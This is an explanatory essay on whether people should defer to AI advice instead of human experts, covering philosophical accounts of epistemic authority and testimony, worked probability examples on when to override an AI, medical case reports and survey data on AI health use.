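# Relying on AI instead of human experts: accuracy, bias and moral judgement in AI advice

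## What epistemic authority is and why AI advice raises the question

When people cannot answer a question, they usually ask someone who knows more, such as a doctor or a scientist. They increasingly ask AI systems instead, especially chatbots, which answer in fluent everyday language. Philosophers study this kind of reliance as a matter of epistemic authority ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief). Some of them, along with some psychologists and doctors, worry that AI may displace human judgement even though its advice may be inaccurate or biased, or may not account for the moral details of a case.

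A man in his sixties had several spells of double vision in the days after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. He contacted the specialist who had treated him, who called the symptoms harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back. The man found this explanation unsatisfactory and was already thinking of a stroke, but when the symptoms came back he asked ChatGPT, hoping for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. The answer relieved him, but he had suffered a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain and a common warning of stroke. The case report, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, attributes the delay to the chatbot's incomplete diagnosis.

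The case is untidy because a human specialist had already offered the same kind of reassurance, the patient partly wanted to hear it again, and the model (version 3.5) is now very old. Still, he asked a machine a question that a few years earlier he could only have asked a person. The answer mattered, which raises the question of whether he had good reason to believe it.

### Authority, expertise and testimony

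*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. On this definition, a source is an epistemic authority for you on a subject at a given time if it is in a much better position than you to know about that subject, it is able and ready to help you find out what you want to know, and you correctly believe both of these things.

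The word "much" rules out small differences. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The reference to time allows authority to lapse. A doctor who has always given sane advice but one day prescribes 4,000 pills a day is no longer your authority on medicine. The belief also has to be correct. In *False Authorities*, Jäger (2024) uses that term for a source that people wrongly think able to help them. One of his examples is an Austrian politician who in 2021 recommended products containing ivermectin, a drug for deworming livestock, against Covid-19. People rushed to pharmacies, and the media reported serious poisonings. Jäger chose the word "source" so that the definition could cover AI systems, though he does not settle whether any authority they have would derive from the people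 behind them.

Expertise differs from epistemic authority. On the philosopher Alvin Goldman's influential account, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a field than most people do, and a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. This standard compares a person with the community, whereas authority depends on who is asking. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being much of a zoologist, and an expert who cannot or will not explain anything is no authority for the person who needs help. Similarly, a chatbot might be an authority on double vision for a retired accountant but not for a neurologist. Whether AI outperforms doctors is therefore a separate question from whether a particular layperson has reason to believe it.

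What the man received from ChatGPT looks like testimony, which in philosophy means learning something on a speaker's word. This is how people get most of what they know about history, science and one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several competing definitions. C. A. J. Coady's requires a speaker who is competent to state the truth and who offers the statement as evidence. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, which depends on what the speaker intends to convey, from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying the information. Hearer testimony fits a chatbot more easily because it doesn't depend on whether software can intend anything, though one can still dispute whether generated text is an act of communication.

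Philosophers also disagree about when you may believe what a speaker tells you. Some think you need positive reasons to regard the speaker as reliable. Others think you may believe people unless you have grounds for doubt, as when a stranger gives you directions. One defence of this second view, dating back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, appeals to a natural human disposition to tell the truth. We can't simply assume that software has such a disposition, so trust in a chatbot has to depend more on evidence that it is reliable.

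To defer is to believe or do what a source says because that source says it. (Whether an authority's word should replace your own reasons or be added to them is a separate dispute.) *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians saw AI outputs together with supposed explanations, some of which contradicted known medical facts. A few participants reacted by thinking that "the model must know something I don't". This is a strong form of deference, because it sets aside a good reason for doubt. The man with double vision is harder to classify, because he had gone looking for a particular answer. He may have deferred to ChatGPT or merely used it to excuse what he already wanted to do.

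Authority over belief also differs from authority to command. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) puts it, while a practical authority's directives are reasons to act. For example, a state that sets a speed limit expects drivers to keep to it whether or not they agree. One person can have both kinds of authority, as with a fire chief who gives orders because she knows more about fires.

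A public dispute in November 2026 illustrates the difference. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that rival executives attacked this prospect. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting AI govern society is different from letting it complete a task. ChatGPT had no power to order the man to do anything. If its answer kept him away from the hospital, it did so by changing what he believed about his symptoms.

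### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train to produce text. Training begins with an enormous body of writing. At each point in it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next a little more likely. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly, including medical ones. People then rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they preferred more probable. When someone asks about double vision, the model builds its reply one fragment at a time from the probabilities that result from this training.

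The early training favours text that resembles what people have written, and the later training favours text that people like. Both favour true answers to some extent, because most medical writing is roughly right and raters tend to prefer correct answers when they can recognise them. But neither checks answers against the facts, so a plausible and pleasing answer can still be false.

Since 2022, developers have trained models on problems whose answers a computer can verify, such as mathematics and code, and have let chatbots search the web before replying. These additions help, sometimes enormously. But no computer can verify in the same way that one man's double vision is harmless, and a web search provides more text rather than an examination of the patient. Many models also write out steps of reasoning before they answer. Lack and colleagues warn that these steps, or the summaries that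 users see, may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Readers therefore cannot confirm a conclusion just by finding the reasoning sensible.

People can have good grounds for relying on something without understanding how it works. Lack and colleagues compare this to prescribing drugs. Doctors do not always know exactly how a drug works, but they prescribe it because good clinical studies show that it helps a certain group of patients. Relying on a chatbot would require the same sort of evidence.

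Such evidence is much easier to get for narrow predictive systems, such as a program that reads chest scans for signs of pneumonia. These systems take one kind of input and give one kind of output, so researchers can compare thousands of a scan reader's outputs with confirmed diagnoses. Lange thinks that few current AI systems meet the conditions for justified deference. He names narrow medical imaging systems among those that come close, provided they have passed rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to second-guess odd results. Even in medicine, the evidence is weaker than headlines suggest. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies in which AI supposedly outperformed clinicians, and only a tiny fraction of those studies had a design that could reliably show it.

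People can ask a chatbot anything, so nobody can test it on every question it will get. Lack and colleagues call it a "fallacy of composition" to infer general competence from success at one task. A model that spots pneumonia well may fail on rarer diseases or on a different population of patients, and we can infer even less about a chatbot from that model's success. Everyday experience does not make up for the missing tests either. In another of their examples, the owner of a washing machine that keeps underestimating its finishing time soon learns to discount the display, because the owner sees when the wash actually finishes. But someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom that later fades may never learn whether the answer was right.

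### The argument, claim by claim

The case against relying on AI advice is a chain of four claims, and the evidence for one can be strong while the evidence for the next is thin:

1. People defer to AI on questions they would once have taken to a human expert.
2. The advice is sometimes wrong, biased or morally unsuited to the case.
3. Users do not catch the bad advice.
4. Human skill, and trust in human experts, weaken over time.

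Counting the people who use AI doesn't show whether they defer to it. To show that, one has to know what they believed before they asked and whether the answer changed what they believed or did. Lack and colleagues are worried about deference, but they describe the evidence outside clinical settings as largely anecdotal.

To show that advice is wrong, researchers need questions like the ones people really ask and an independent standard for the right answers. They also need to measure how much each mistake matters, because sending a healthy person to a doctor does far less harm than telling someone with a transient ischaemic attack to rest. Testing for bias requires a different design, because an answer can look fine on its own and still differ from the one another person would have received. The natural method is a counterfactual test, in which researchers change one feature of the question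 that should not matter, such as the patient's name, and see whether the advice changes. Moral unsuitability is the hardest to measure, since there is often no agreed right answer. Advice about whether to continue a gruelling treatment may get every medical fact right but ignore what the patient cares about, and researchers can detect that failure only if they first find out what that is.

Experiments are needed to find out whether users catch bad advice. These experiments must give participants good advice as well as bad, because otherwise a person who rejects everything would look like an excellent judge.

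Loss of skill takes the longest to study. Lange argues that a specialist who consistently defers to a machine might end up passively passing on its decisions and lose the ability to check them. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, locates the danger in "unstructured delegation", in which AI systems take over the work of evaluation while people develop no new practices to keep using their own judgement. Both are arguments about what could happen. Measuring loss of skill would mean testing the same practitioners without the tool, before and after a period of using it, ideally alongside colleagues who never had it. Measuring trust in doctors or scientists would require repeated surveys and some way to separate the effect of AI from other reasons people lose trust.

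A model's error rate is a poor guide to the harm it does, because a mistake that the user catches does little harm. If people lose skill, they will catch fewer mistakes, and a tolerable amount of harm could grow. Skill might even fade fastest where the advice is excellent, because people then have the least reason to stay alert.

Even if all four claims are true, it doesn't follow that people are worse off for asking a chatbot, because that depends on the advice they would otherwise get. Suppose a hundred people with a worrying symptom consult a chatbot. It gives ten of them bad advice, which eight follow, and everyone who gets good advice follows it, so eight people choose wrongly. The chatbot has helped on balance if twenty would have chosen wrongly on their own, but it has done harm if they could all have rung a nurse and only three would then have chosen wrongly.

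The alternative to AI advice varies widely from person to person. Some people can see a good doctor the same afternoon. Others would ask a relative or listen to a politician's views on horse dewormer. The man with double vision had a specialist's opinion, but it had also misled him. Some people would ask nobody. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes another man in his early sixties, who developed chest discomfort, pain in his lower teeth and a cold sweat in August 2025. He thought the cause was his teeth or tiredness. His pulse and blood pressure readings at home did not alarm him, and the nearby cardiology clinics were closed that day. He typed his symptoms into a commercial AI system, which, according to the report, prompted him to seek emergency care for what turned out to be a heart attack.

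Doctors publish the cases they find striking, so neither man's story shows how often chatbots help or harm. But for the man with the heart attack, the alternative to a chatbot was sitting at home with a toothache, not seeing a cardiologist. A study that graded the AI's answer only against a cardiologist's would miss that.

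## Whether an AI system can be an authority, and how much weight its word deserves

Both men acted on a chatbot's answer much as they might have acted on a doctor's. A doctor can be an epistemic authority for a patient, but philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot, or any AI system, can be one. They also disagree about whether you should simply adopt an authority's answer or weigh it along with everything else you know. Someone who refuses to call an AI system an authority still has to decide how far to rely on it.

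### Authority without beliefs

The main argument against AI authority starts from the usual view that an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than the person who consults it. Knowing something requires believing it, and on most accounts AI systems have no beliefs. An AI system therefore can't be an authority, however often its answers are right.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald answered this argument in 2025. According to *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, a critique by Mizrahi (2025), he starts from the many similarities between how people use LLMs and how novices use human experts. Anyone who takes these similarities seriously has three options: deny that AI systems are authorities anyway, credit them with beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald changes the definition. On his account, deferring to an LLM means treating its outputs as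 signs of the truth strong enough for you to believe what they suggest. The outputs deserve this treatment if they reliably match the facts, even if the LLM believes nothing.

Lange also rejects any definition of authority that requires beliefs, on the grounds that AI systems very plausibly already serve as authorities. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that they do. Hauswald has a better argument, which Bell (2026) reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*: people already defer to things other than AI that have no beliefs or give no testimony. A cook who trusts a thermometer over her own guess would be a simple example. Some AI developers also describe their systems by the role they play. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, call LLMs "epistemic agents" in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* because LLMs pursue knowledge-related goals on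 their own and shape what the public knows.

Bell thinks that Hauswald's definition is too broad because it reduces authority to reliability. A tree's rings would count as an authority on the tree's age, since they reliably indicate it. Jäger's definition partly answers this objection by requiring a source to be able and ready to help you find out what you want to know, which excludes tree rings. A chatbot may qualify because it responds to your particular question and follow-ups, but it is unclear whether software can be "ready" in this sense or whether only the people behind it can.

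Bell prefers to keep the old concepts and reason about AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers, checking each time whether the differences between them matter. Suppose two chatbots disagree about a rash and you know no dermatology. If they were two doctors, you would look at their track records, whether other doctors agreed with them, and any interests that might bias them. The same evidence can help you judge which chatbot is likely to be right, whereas redefining "authority" would not. However, agreement among doctors counts as evidence because they have examined the patient or studied the disease at least partly separately. Chatbots trained on much the same text may not be independent in this way, so their agreement may count for less.

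### Experts, instruments and medical method

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can be experts, no matter how accurate they are. Their argument draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the person who has it. On this approach, expertise requires understanding. According to Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, the argument takes understanding to involve recognising that something is true, appreciating why its truth matters, and being able to act on it. AI systems can do none of this. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, Ferrario and his co-authors hold that the two form a "hybrid" agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. By itself, the system can have only weak authority in certain contexts, according to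 *New Publication*, the University of Zurich's notice about the paper.

The idea of a hybrid fits a radiologist who uses a scan reader every day and knows what its mistakes look like, but it fits a layperson alone with a chatbot much less well, because neither has medical understanding. Patients mostly want a correct answer, and in ordinary cases a system that is right more often seems to provide one whether or not it understands medicine. Understanding matters more in unusual cases. A neurologist who knows why double vision after a heart procedure could mean a stroke can notice when a case departs from the usual pattern, and a good record on ordinary cases doesn't show that an AI system can do the same.

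The philosopher Eloïse Boisseau objects to comparing AI with experts at all. In a talk abstract, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she complained that people "unscrupulously" present such systems as able to make decisions and issue diagnoses. She argued against the comparison at length in a 2026 paper. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that people who make the comparison need to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They are right at least that authority doesn't require expertise, since a grandmother who explains how fish breathe is an authority for her grandchild without being an expert.

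Majszak and Sartori also think that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert, and that AI may be both. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had argued that scientists' grounds for relying on deep learning (the technique behind LLMs and most scan readers) are of a new kind, which can't be reduced to their grounds for trusting either instruments or experts. This view is understandable. We trust a thermometer partly because engineers know exactly how it works, and a doctor partly because of her training and standing among colleagues. A chatbot has neither sort of backing, so the case for trusting it has to rest almost entirely on tests of its answers.

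Kerasidou and Kerasidou, following the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, argue that a doctor's opinion carries authority because it results from a good method of inquiry, not because the doctor has some special contact with the truth. Western medicine forms hypotheses, tests them against observation and looks for causes, while machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data without any theory of what produces them. Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that until medicine works out how to absorb this different kind of knowledge, authority should stay with medical practice, and doctors should treat AI as one more useful tool.

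Kerasidou and Kerasidou discuss an objection from Alex John London, who points out that doctors also rely on things they can't explain, such as lithium, which they prescribe to stabilise mood without knowing why it works. London thinks that producing good results matters more than being able to explain them. Kerasidou and Kerasidou accept that medicine has such gaps, but say that it tries to close them, for example through randomised trials, instead of settling for correlations. In their view, someone who accepts a thing merely because it works has a practical reason to use it but no reason to think it true.

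Randomised trials are a difficulty for the argument from method. A trial can show that a drug makes people better without showing how, so medicine's own method already accepts results without explanations. Researchers could also run such a trial on a diagnostic AI system, by having some randomly chosen clinics use it and comparing what happens to their patients. A system that did well would then have the backing of medical practice. "It works" is also not always a merely practical reason, because a record of regularly correct diagnoses is evidence that the next one will be correct too. The argument from method is much stronger against systems that nobody has tested in this way, and general chatbots haven't been tested like this on most of the questions people ask them.

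### The testimony gap

Another group of objections concerns responsibility. If a doctor tells you that your symptoms are harmless and they aren't, you can demand an explanation, and you can blame her. Most philosophers think it makes no sense to blame a machine. When a machine causes harm that no human could have foreseen or controlled, there may be nobody to hold responsible, which philosophers call a "responsibility gap". *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots give rise to such gaps in an especially convincing form. (Legal liability is a separate matter.)

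Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a gap in responsibility leads to a gap in testimony. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats assertion as an action that commits you to defending your claim with reasons, accepting what follows from it, and behaving accordingly. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run, so the child doesn't really understand the words. If speakers must answer for what they assert, and machines can't answer for anything, then machines can't assert anything. On this view, their outputs don't count as testimony and by themselves give us no reason to believe anything.

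Sparrow and Flenady compare an AI system's outputs to the squawks of a parrot, an example they take from Brandom. The parrot has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. You can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as you can read a temperature off a thermometer. But you make that inference yourself. The parrot has no idea that red things are coloured or that they aren't green, and it hasn't committed itself to anything. Sparrow and Flenady think an AI system's output can justify a belief only once a human being has vouched for the machine by taking responsibility for the quality of what it produces. Usually a designer, manufacturer or regulator has already done so, and people who think they are relying on the machine are really relying on whoever vouched for it.

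Someone challenged for vouching for a machine cannot just point to its output, which would be an excuse and not a justification, but they don't have to explain fully how the machine works. Sparrow and Flenady accept that it may be enough for the person to have seen the machine work reliably over time, provided relevant peers consider that person's past judgement sound. The community can later revise its view of whether the vouching was justified, much as judges revise earlier rulings.

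This concession brings them close to Hauswald. Both accept observed reliability as a reason to rely on a machine, and they disagree mainly about whether a person has to vouch for it. That disagreement can be important to someone with a worrying symptom. A hospital that introduces a system to read scans vouches for it in that particular use, whereas a company vouches for very little when it offers a chatbot for every purpose with a notice that it can make mistakes.

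Not everyone accepts that machines are incapable of testimony. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss "quasi-testimony", on which a device can assert or testify under certain conditions even though it differs from a human speaker in four relevant ways. But a new term doesn't solve the problem of accountability. The problem also comes up in research, where scientists depend on collaborators' work that they can't check themselves. According to Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, philosophers largely agree that this kind of science requires trust, and they think trust is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions.

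Mizrahi argues against Hauswald that if LLMs cannot take responsibility for their outputs and nobody can hold them accountable, they do not deserve the "epistemic respect" that we owe to authorities. He also argues that LLMs are "bullshit machines", and that bullshit deserves no such respect either. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, bullshit is talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald's reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective is titled "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" The question is fair, because people rightly rely on thermometers, which have no concern for the truth.

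The argument from responsibility is harder to dismiss, but it conflates two reasons to value accountability. First, accountability is some evidence of reliability, because a doctor who could lose her licence has a motive to check before she speaks. If tests had already shown that a chatbot was reliable, a patient wouldn't need that kind of evidence. Second, accountability gives the patient someone to turn to after a mistake, which test results can't do. So a patient could have good reason to believe a chatbot's answer and still be worse off than with a doctor if the answer turned out to be wrong.

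### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Even if an AI system qualifies as an authority, or someone suitable has vouched for it, you still need to know what to do with its answer when you have an opinion of your own. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons for and against it, a view known as preemption. She took her inspiration from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law (Jarczewski, 2025, *Making sense of epistemic authority*). Raz held that when a legitimate authority tells people what to do, the instruction replaces some of the reasons they would otherwise have acted on.

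The best argument for preemption, which also goes back to Raz, rests on the authority's track record. If a source is right more often than you are, you will get the most right answers by copying it, because each time you let your own opinion change the result, you risk replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

A small calculation shows the force of this. Imagine a series of yes-or-no questions on which an AI system is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time. "Yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Your errors are also independent of the AI's, so knowing that the AI got a question wrong tells you nothing about whether you did. Out of 100 questions:

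- you and the AI are both right on 63 (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63)
- only the AI is right on 27
- only you are right on 7
- you are both wrong on 3

The AI is right on 27 of the 34 questions where you disagree with it, a probability of 0.79, and on 63 of the 66 where you agree, a probability of 0.95. Its answer is therefore the better choice in both cases, and your opinion only affects how confident you should be in it. If you went with your own opinion in half of the disagreements, you would get 80 questions right instead of 90.

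The main rival to preemption is the total evidence view, which Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and others have defended. On this view, you should treat an authority's word as one strong reason and weigh it with your others. In the example, both views lead you to the same answer but leave you with different levels of confidence, which can affect what you do. Suppose the AI says your symptom is harmless, and you suspect that it isn't. You will put the chance that it is serious at 10% if you set your suspicion aside, and at 21% if you count it. Someone who would go to hospital for any risk above 15% should therefore go only if they count their suspicion. The track-record argument doesn't account for this difference because it considers only how often you are right and treats every mistake as equally bad.

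Other people's opinions can change which answer someone should accept, as well as how confident they should be in it. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, three advisers who are each right 70% of the time all disagree with it, and all four make errors independently. The probability that the AI is right and all three advisers are wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.0243. The probability that the AI is wrong and all three are right is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.0343. One of these must have happened, so the probability that the AI is right is 0.0243/0.0586, or 0.41. Someone who ignored the advisers because the AI is more accurate than any one of them would be wrong more often than right in such cases.

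Background knowledge can also overturn an answer. Suppose a condition affects 50 people in every 1,000, and an AI system is right about 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. The system correctly identifies 45 people with the condition but wrongly identifies 95 of the 950 without it, so only 45 of its 140 positive results, or 32%, are correct. A user who knows that the condition is rare has a strong reason to doubt a positive result, unless the system has already taken the rarity into account, which the user may be unable to check.

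Popowicz objects to preemption in medicine on different grounds, arguing that many of a patient's questions aren't purely medical because the right treatment depends partly on what the patient values. He thinks a doctor's job is to help the patient work out which reasons are good ones, not to hand over a belief that replaces those reasons.

### Why preemption is riskier with AI

Lange argues that three standard objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is an AI system. Human authorities and AI systems can both miss things that the person asking them knows, but an AI system's good record and hidden reasoning encourage people to assume that it has already considered whatever they know, and so to treat it as infallible. The man with double vision could easily have made this mistake. ChatGPT had no information about him beyond what he typed and could not examine his eyes.

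Another objection, from Lackey, is that preemption can trap people in bad communities. A cult member who replaces his own reasons with the leader's loses the doubts that might have led him to leave. Lange thinks AI makes such traps harder to notice, since it can shape what people see and does not hesitate or show self-doubt as a struggling human expert might. Chatbots, however, now often express doubt and set out reasons. These signs help only if they are connected to how likely the answer is to be right, and Lack and colleagues' warning about displayed reasoning applies here. A chatbot that sounded equally unsure about everything would not help its users spot its mistakes.

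The remaining objection is that people who give up their own reasons may be left with no grounds for their beliefs except the authority's word. A human expert can usually supply new reasons, whereas many AI systems give only a result. Lange's example is a doctor who adopts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case led to it and stops thinking about the case for herself. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, describes the same difficulty. Two equally experienced doctors who disagree will explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's errors, but when a doctor disagrees with an algorithm, it is unclear how much weight the algorithm's suggestion should get.

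A defender of preemption has a partial reply. A source should replace your own reasons only if it is a reliable authority, so you can still use any evidence that it isn't. The patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills a day may stop trusting him, even without knowing enough pharmacology to argue with him. This reply works less well for AI, because the mistakes people are likely to miss are less obvious than that.

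Lange himself favours a total evidence view. He thinks users should defer strongly to an AI system that has a well-established advantage over them, but should withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
2. Evidence suggests that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making the same errors.
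3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of their own that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of these conditions holds, the user defers, as a defender of preemption would also recommend. In practice, Lange's rule looks a lot like preemption with a list of exceptions. It also departs from the total evidence view as he defines it. On that view, a hunch that disagrees with the AI should lower your confidence a little, as it did in the calculation above, but a hunch doesn't meet any of the four conditions. The rule differs from preemption mainly in the fourth condition, which allows evidence about the question itself to count against the AI's answer. A fact about your own body that you forgot to mention might qualify, but a textbook fact probably won't, because the system has very likely taken it into account.

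### Whether a layperson could apply the conditions

Ordinary users would find most of these conditions hard to check. A clinically validated AI scan reader comes with a description of what it is for, so a user can at least look up whether a case falls outside its domain. A general chatbot has no such description, so the condition about domains, read strictly, would rule out deferring to it on almost any question.

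Systematic bias is even harder for one person to detect, because she sees only the answer she was given. She has to have heard of researchers' work comparing many answers, and to trust those researchers.

Disagreement is much easier to notice, because anyone can ask a second source. Deciding whether that source is comparably reliable is harder, as with the two chatbots and the rash. Agreement between sources doesn't prove much either. The man with double vision already had a specialist's opinion, and it was as reassuring as ChatGPT's.

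Laypeople do best with the fourth condition. This man knew better than anyone when his double vision came and how long it lasted. Lange suggests that users with relevant facts like these can give them to the system and ask again. But they have to recognise which facts are relevant, and they often need an expert for that. The man with the heart attack did not know that pain in his lower teeth could come from his heart, so typing it in helped only because the system made the connection.

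These difficulties reflect a general tension, described in *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing things on its authority. Someone with enough evidence to check a source thoroughly may hardly need that source. The paper also draws attention to the division of labour between experts and laypeople, which offers a way to resolve the tension. One patient can't test a chatbot on thousands of cases, but researchers can, a regulator can publish what they find, and the patient can contribute what only she knows. Lange's conditions make more sense as tasks shared among these people than as a checklist for one patient.

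### What it is worth to know where the AI is weak

A second calculation shows how much your own contribution could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 95% of 900 of them right, but only 50% of the other 100, which all belong to one area. You get 80% right in both groups. The table shows how many you would get right under different policies.

| What you do | Right answers out of 1,000 |
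|---|---|
| Never defer to the AI | 800 |
| Override it on 50 of the weak questions and, by mistake, on 200 of the strong ones | 890 |
| Always defer to the AI | 905 |
| Override it on exactly the 100 weak questions | 935 |

Always deferring to the AI gives 855 right answers in its strong area and 50 in its weak one, for a total of 905. Using your own judgement only in the weak area raises the 50 to 80 and the total to 935. In a case like this, the best policy is to defer to the AI only in its strong area.

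But you get this gain only if you can recognise the weak area. On average, using your own judgement gains 0.3 of a right answer for each weak question and loses 0.15 for each strong one, so overriding the AI helps only if more than a third of the questions you override it on are weak. The user in the second row of the table finds half of the weak questions but wrongly suspects 200 of the strong ones, and would have done better by always deferring.

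Your disagreements with the AI are a poor guide to its weak area. If your errors are independent of the AI's, you will disagree on 257 of the 1,000 questions, but only 50 of these will be in the weak area, and the AI will be right on 181 of the 257. Disagreement is a reason to look again, but it isn't a reason to prefer your own answer unless you have some other sign that the AI handles that kind of question badly.

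### When errors are shared

All these calculations assume that errors are independent, but in practice they are often correlated. A patient may have read the same health websites that a developer used to train the chatbot. Some questions are also hard for both people and machines.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the AI is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time. If you are wrong on every question the AI gets wrong, you and the AI disagree on 20 questions, and the AI is right on all of them. You agree on the other 80 and are both right on 70 of those, so an answer you agree on is right with probability 0.875. That is slightly lower than the 0.90 for the AI's answer alone, because all the AI's mistakes fall among the questions on which you agree. When the errors were independent, agreement raised the probability to 0.95.

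Shared errors also reduce what a group of advisers can tell you. If the three people who disagree with the AI all got their opinion from the same article, they are right or wrong together and count as one adviser. The AI is then right with probability 0.79 rather than 0.41, so its answer is the better choice. The same applies to three chatbots trained on much the same text.

In the example with 1,000 questions, shared weakness can remove the benefit of human judgement. If you also get only half of the AI's 100 hard questions right, overriding it on those questions leaves you with 905 right answers, the same as always deferring. If you get only 40 of them right, you end up with 895.

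ChatGPT told the man with double vision the same thing his specialist had, and it would have been natural for him to take comfort from that. But neither had examined him while he was seeing double, and if both were working from the same incomplete description of his symptoms, ChatGPT's opinion added very little to the specialist's.

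## Who asks AI for advice and why they believe it

Like the two men who typed their symptoms into a chatbot, between a quarter and a third of American adults ask AI about their health, according to recent polls. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, polled on the subject in late winter and asked a different question in May. Gallup had already run a larger survey with the nonprofit West Health, which reported the results in *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026).

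| Poll | When | US adults | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | Oct–Dec 2025 | 5,660 | Have used AI tools or chatbots for physical or mental healthcare information or advice | about 25% |
| KFF, first poll | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,343 | Sought such information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, second poll | May 2026 | 2,480 | Use AI for health information and advice at least monthly | 29% |

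Far more people still get health advice from professionals than from AI. In KFF's first poll, 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year, and 68% had used a search engine. But AI is catching up quickly, since only 17% used it monthly for health in June 2024. AI use may also be higher than reported, because many search engines now show AI-written summaries, and people who read them may not count this as asking AI.

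In a KFF survey, 27% of all adults said they had used AI in the past year to look up symptoms or conditions. 19% had used it for test results or diagnoses, 19% to compare treatments, and 16% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A mistake about whether to see a doctor is especially likely to go unnoticed, because the person who wrongly stays at home never meets the doctor who would have corrected it.

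Chatbot companies can study conversations directly instead of relying on people's memories, as polls do. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) used an LLM to sort more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Microsoft's chatbot in January 2026. About 40% asked for general information, such as how a drug works. Nearly one in five concerned a particular person's symptoms, test results or illness, and one in seven of those were about someone other than the user, such as a child or an ageing parent. That matters for accuracy, because a parent can describe a baby's cough but not how the baby feels. Personal questions became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. The researchers work for Microsoft, studied only its product, and could not see what people did after the conversations.

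Young people also ask for advice well beyond health. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an online Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. "Advice" could mean anything from a recipe to a break-up, and asking once was enough to count. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half had used AI no more than a few times in the past month.

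Other surveys cover the more personal questions that people once took to a friend or counsellor. The pollster Ipsos BVA surveyed people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland for the French privacy regulator and an insurer. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). Yet 68% found it easy to discuss things with friends and 61% with parents, so most had people to talk to. In the United States, the research institute RAND found that the share of adolescents and young adults who ask chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13% to 19% between two surveys, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*.

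In an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. This share can be much lower than the survey figures without contradicting them, because the surveys count people and the analysis counts messages. Someone who asks a chatbot about a break-up once and about spreadsheets a hundred times is counted in the surveys but adds very little to the 1.9%.

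### Instead of a doctor, or as well as one

Among people who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Young adults were less likely to follow up about their physical health. Of all adults aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health, and 21% had asked and then not seen a doctor, which is more than half of those who asked.

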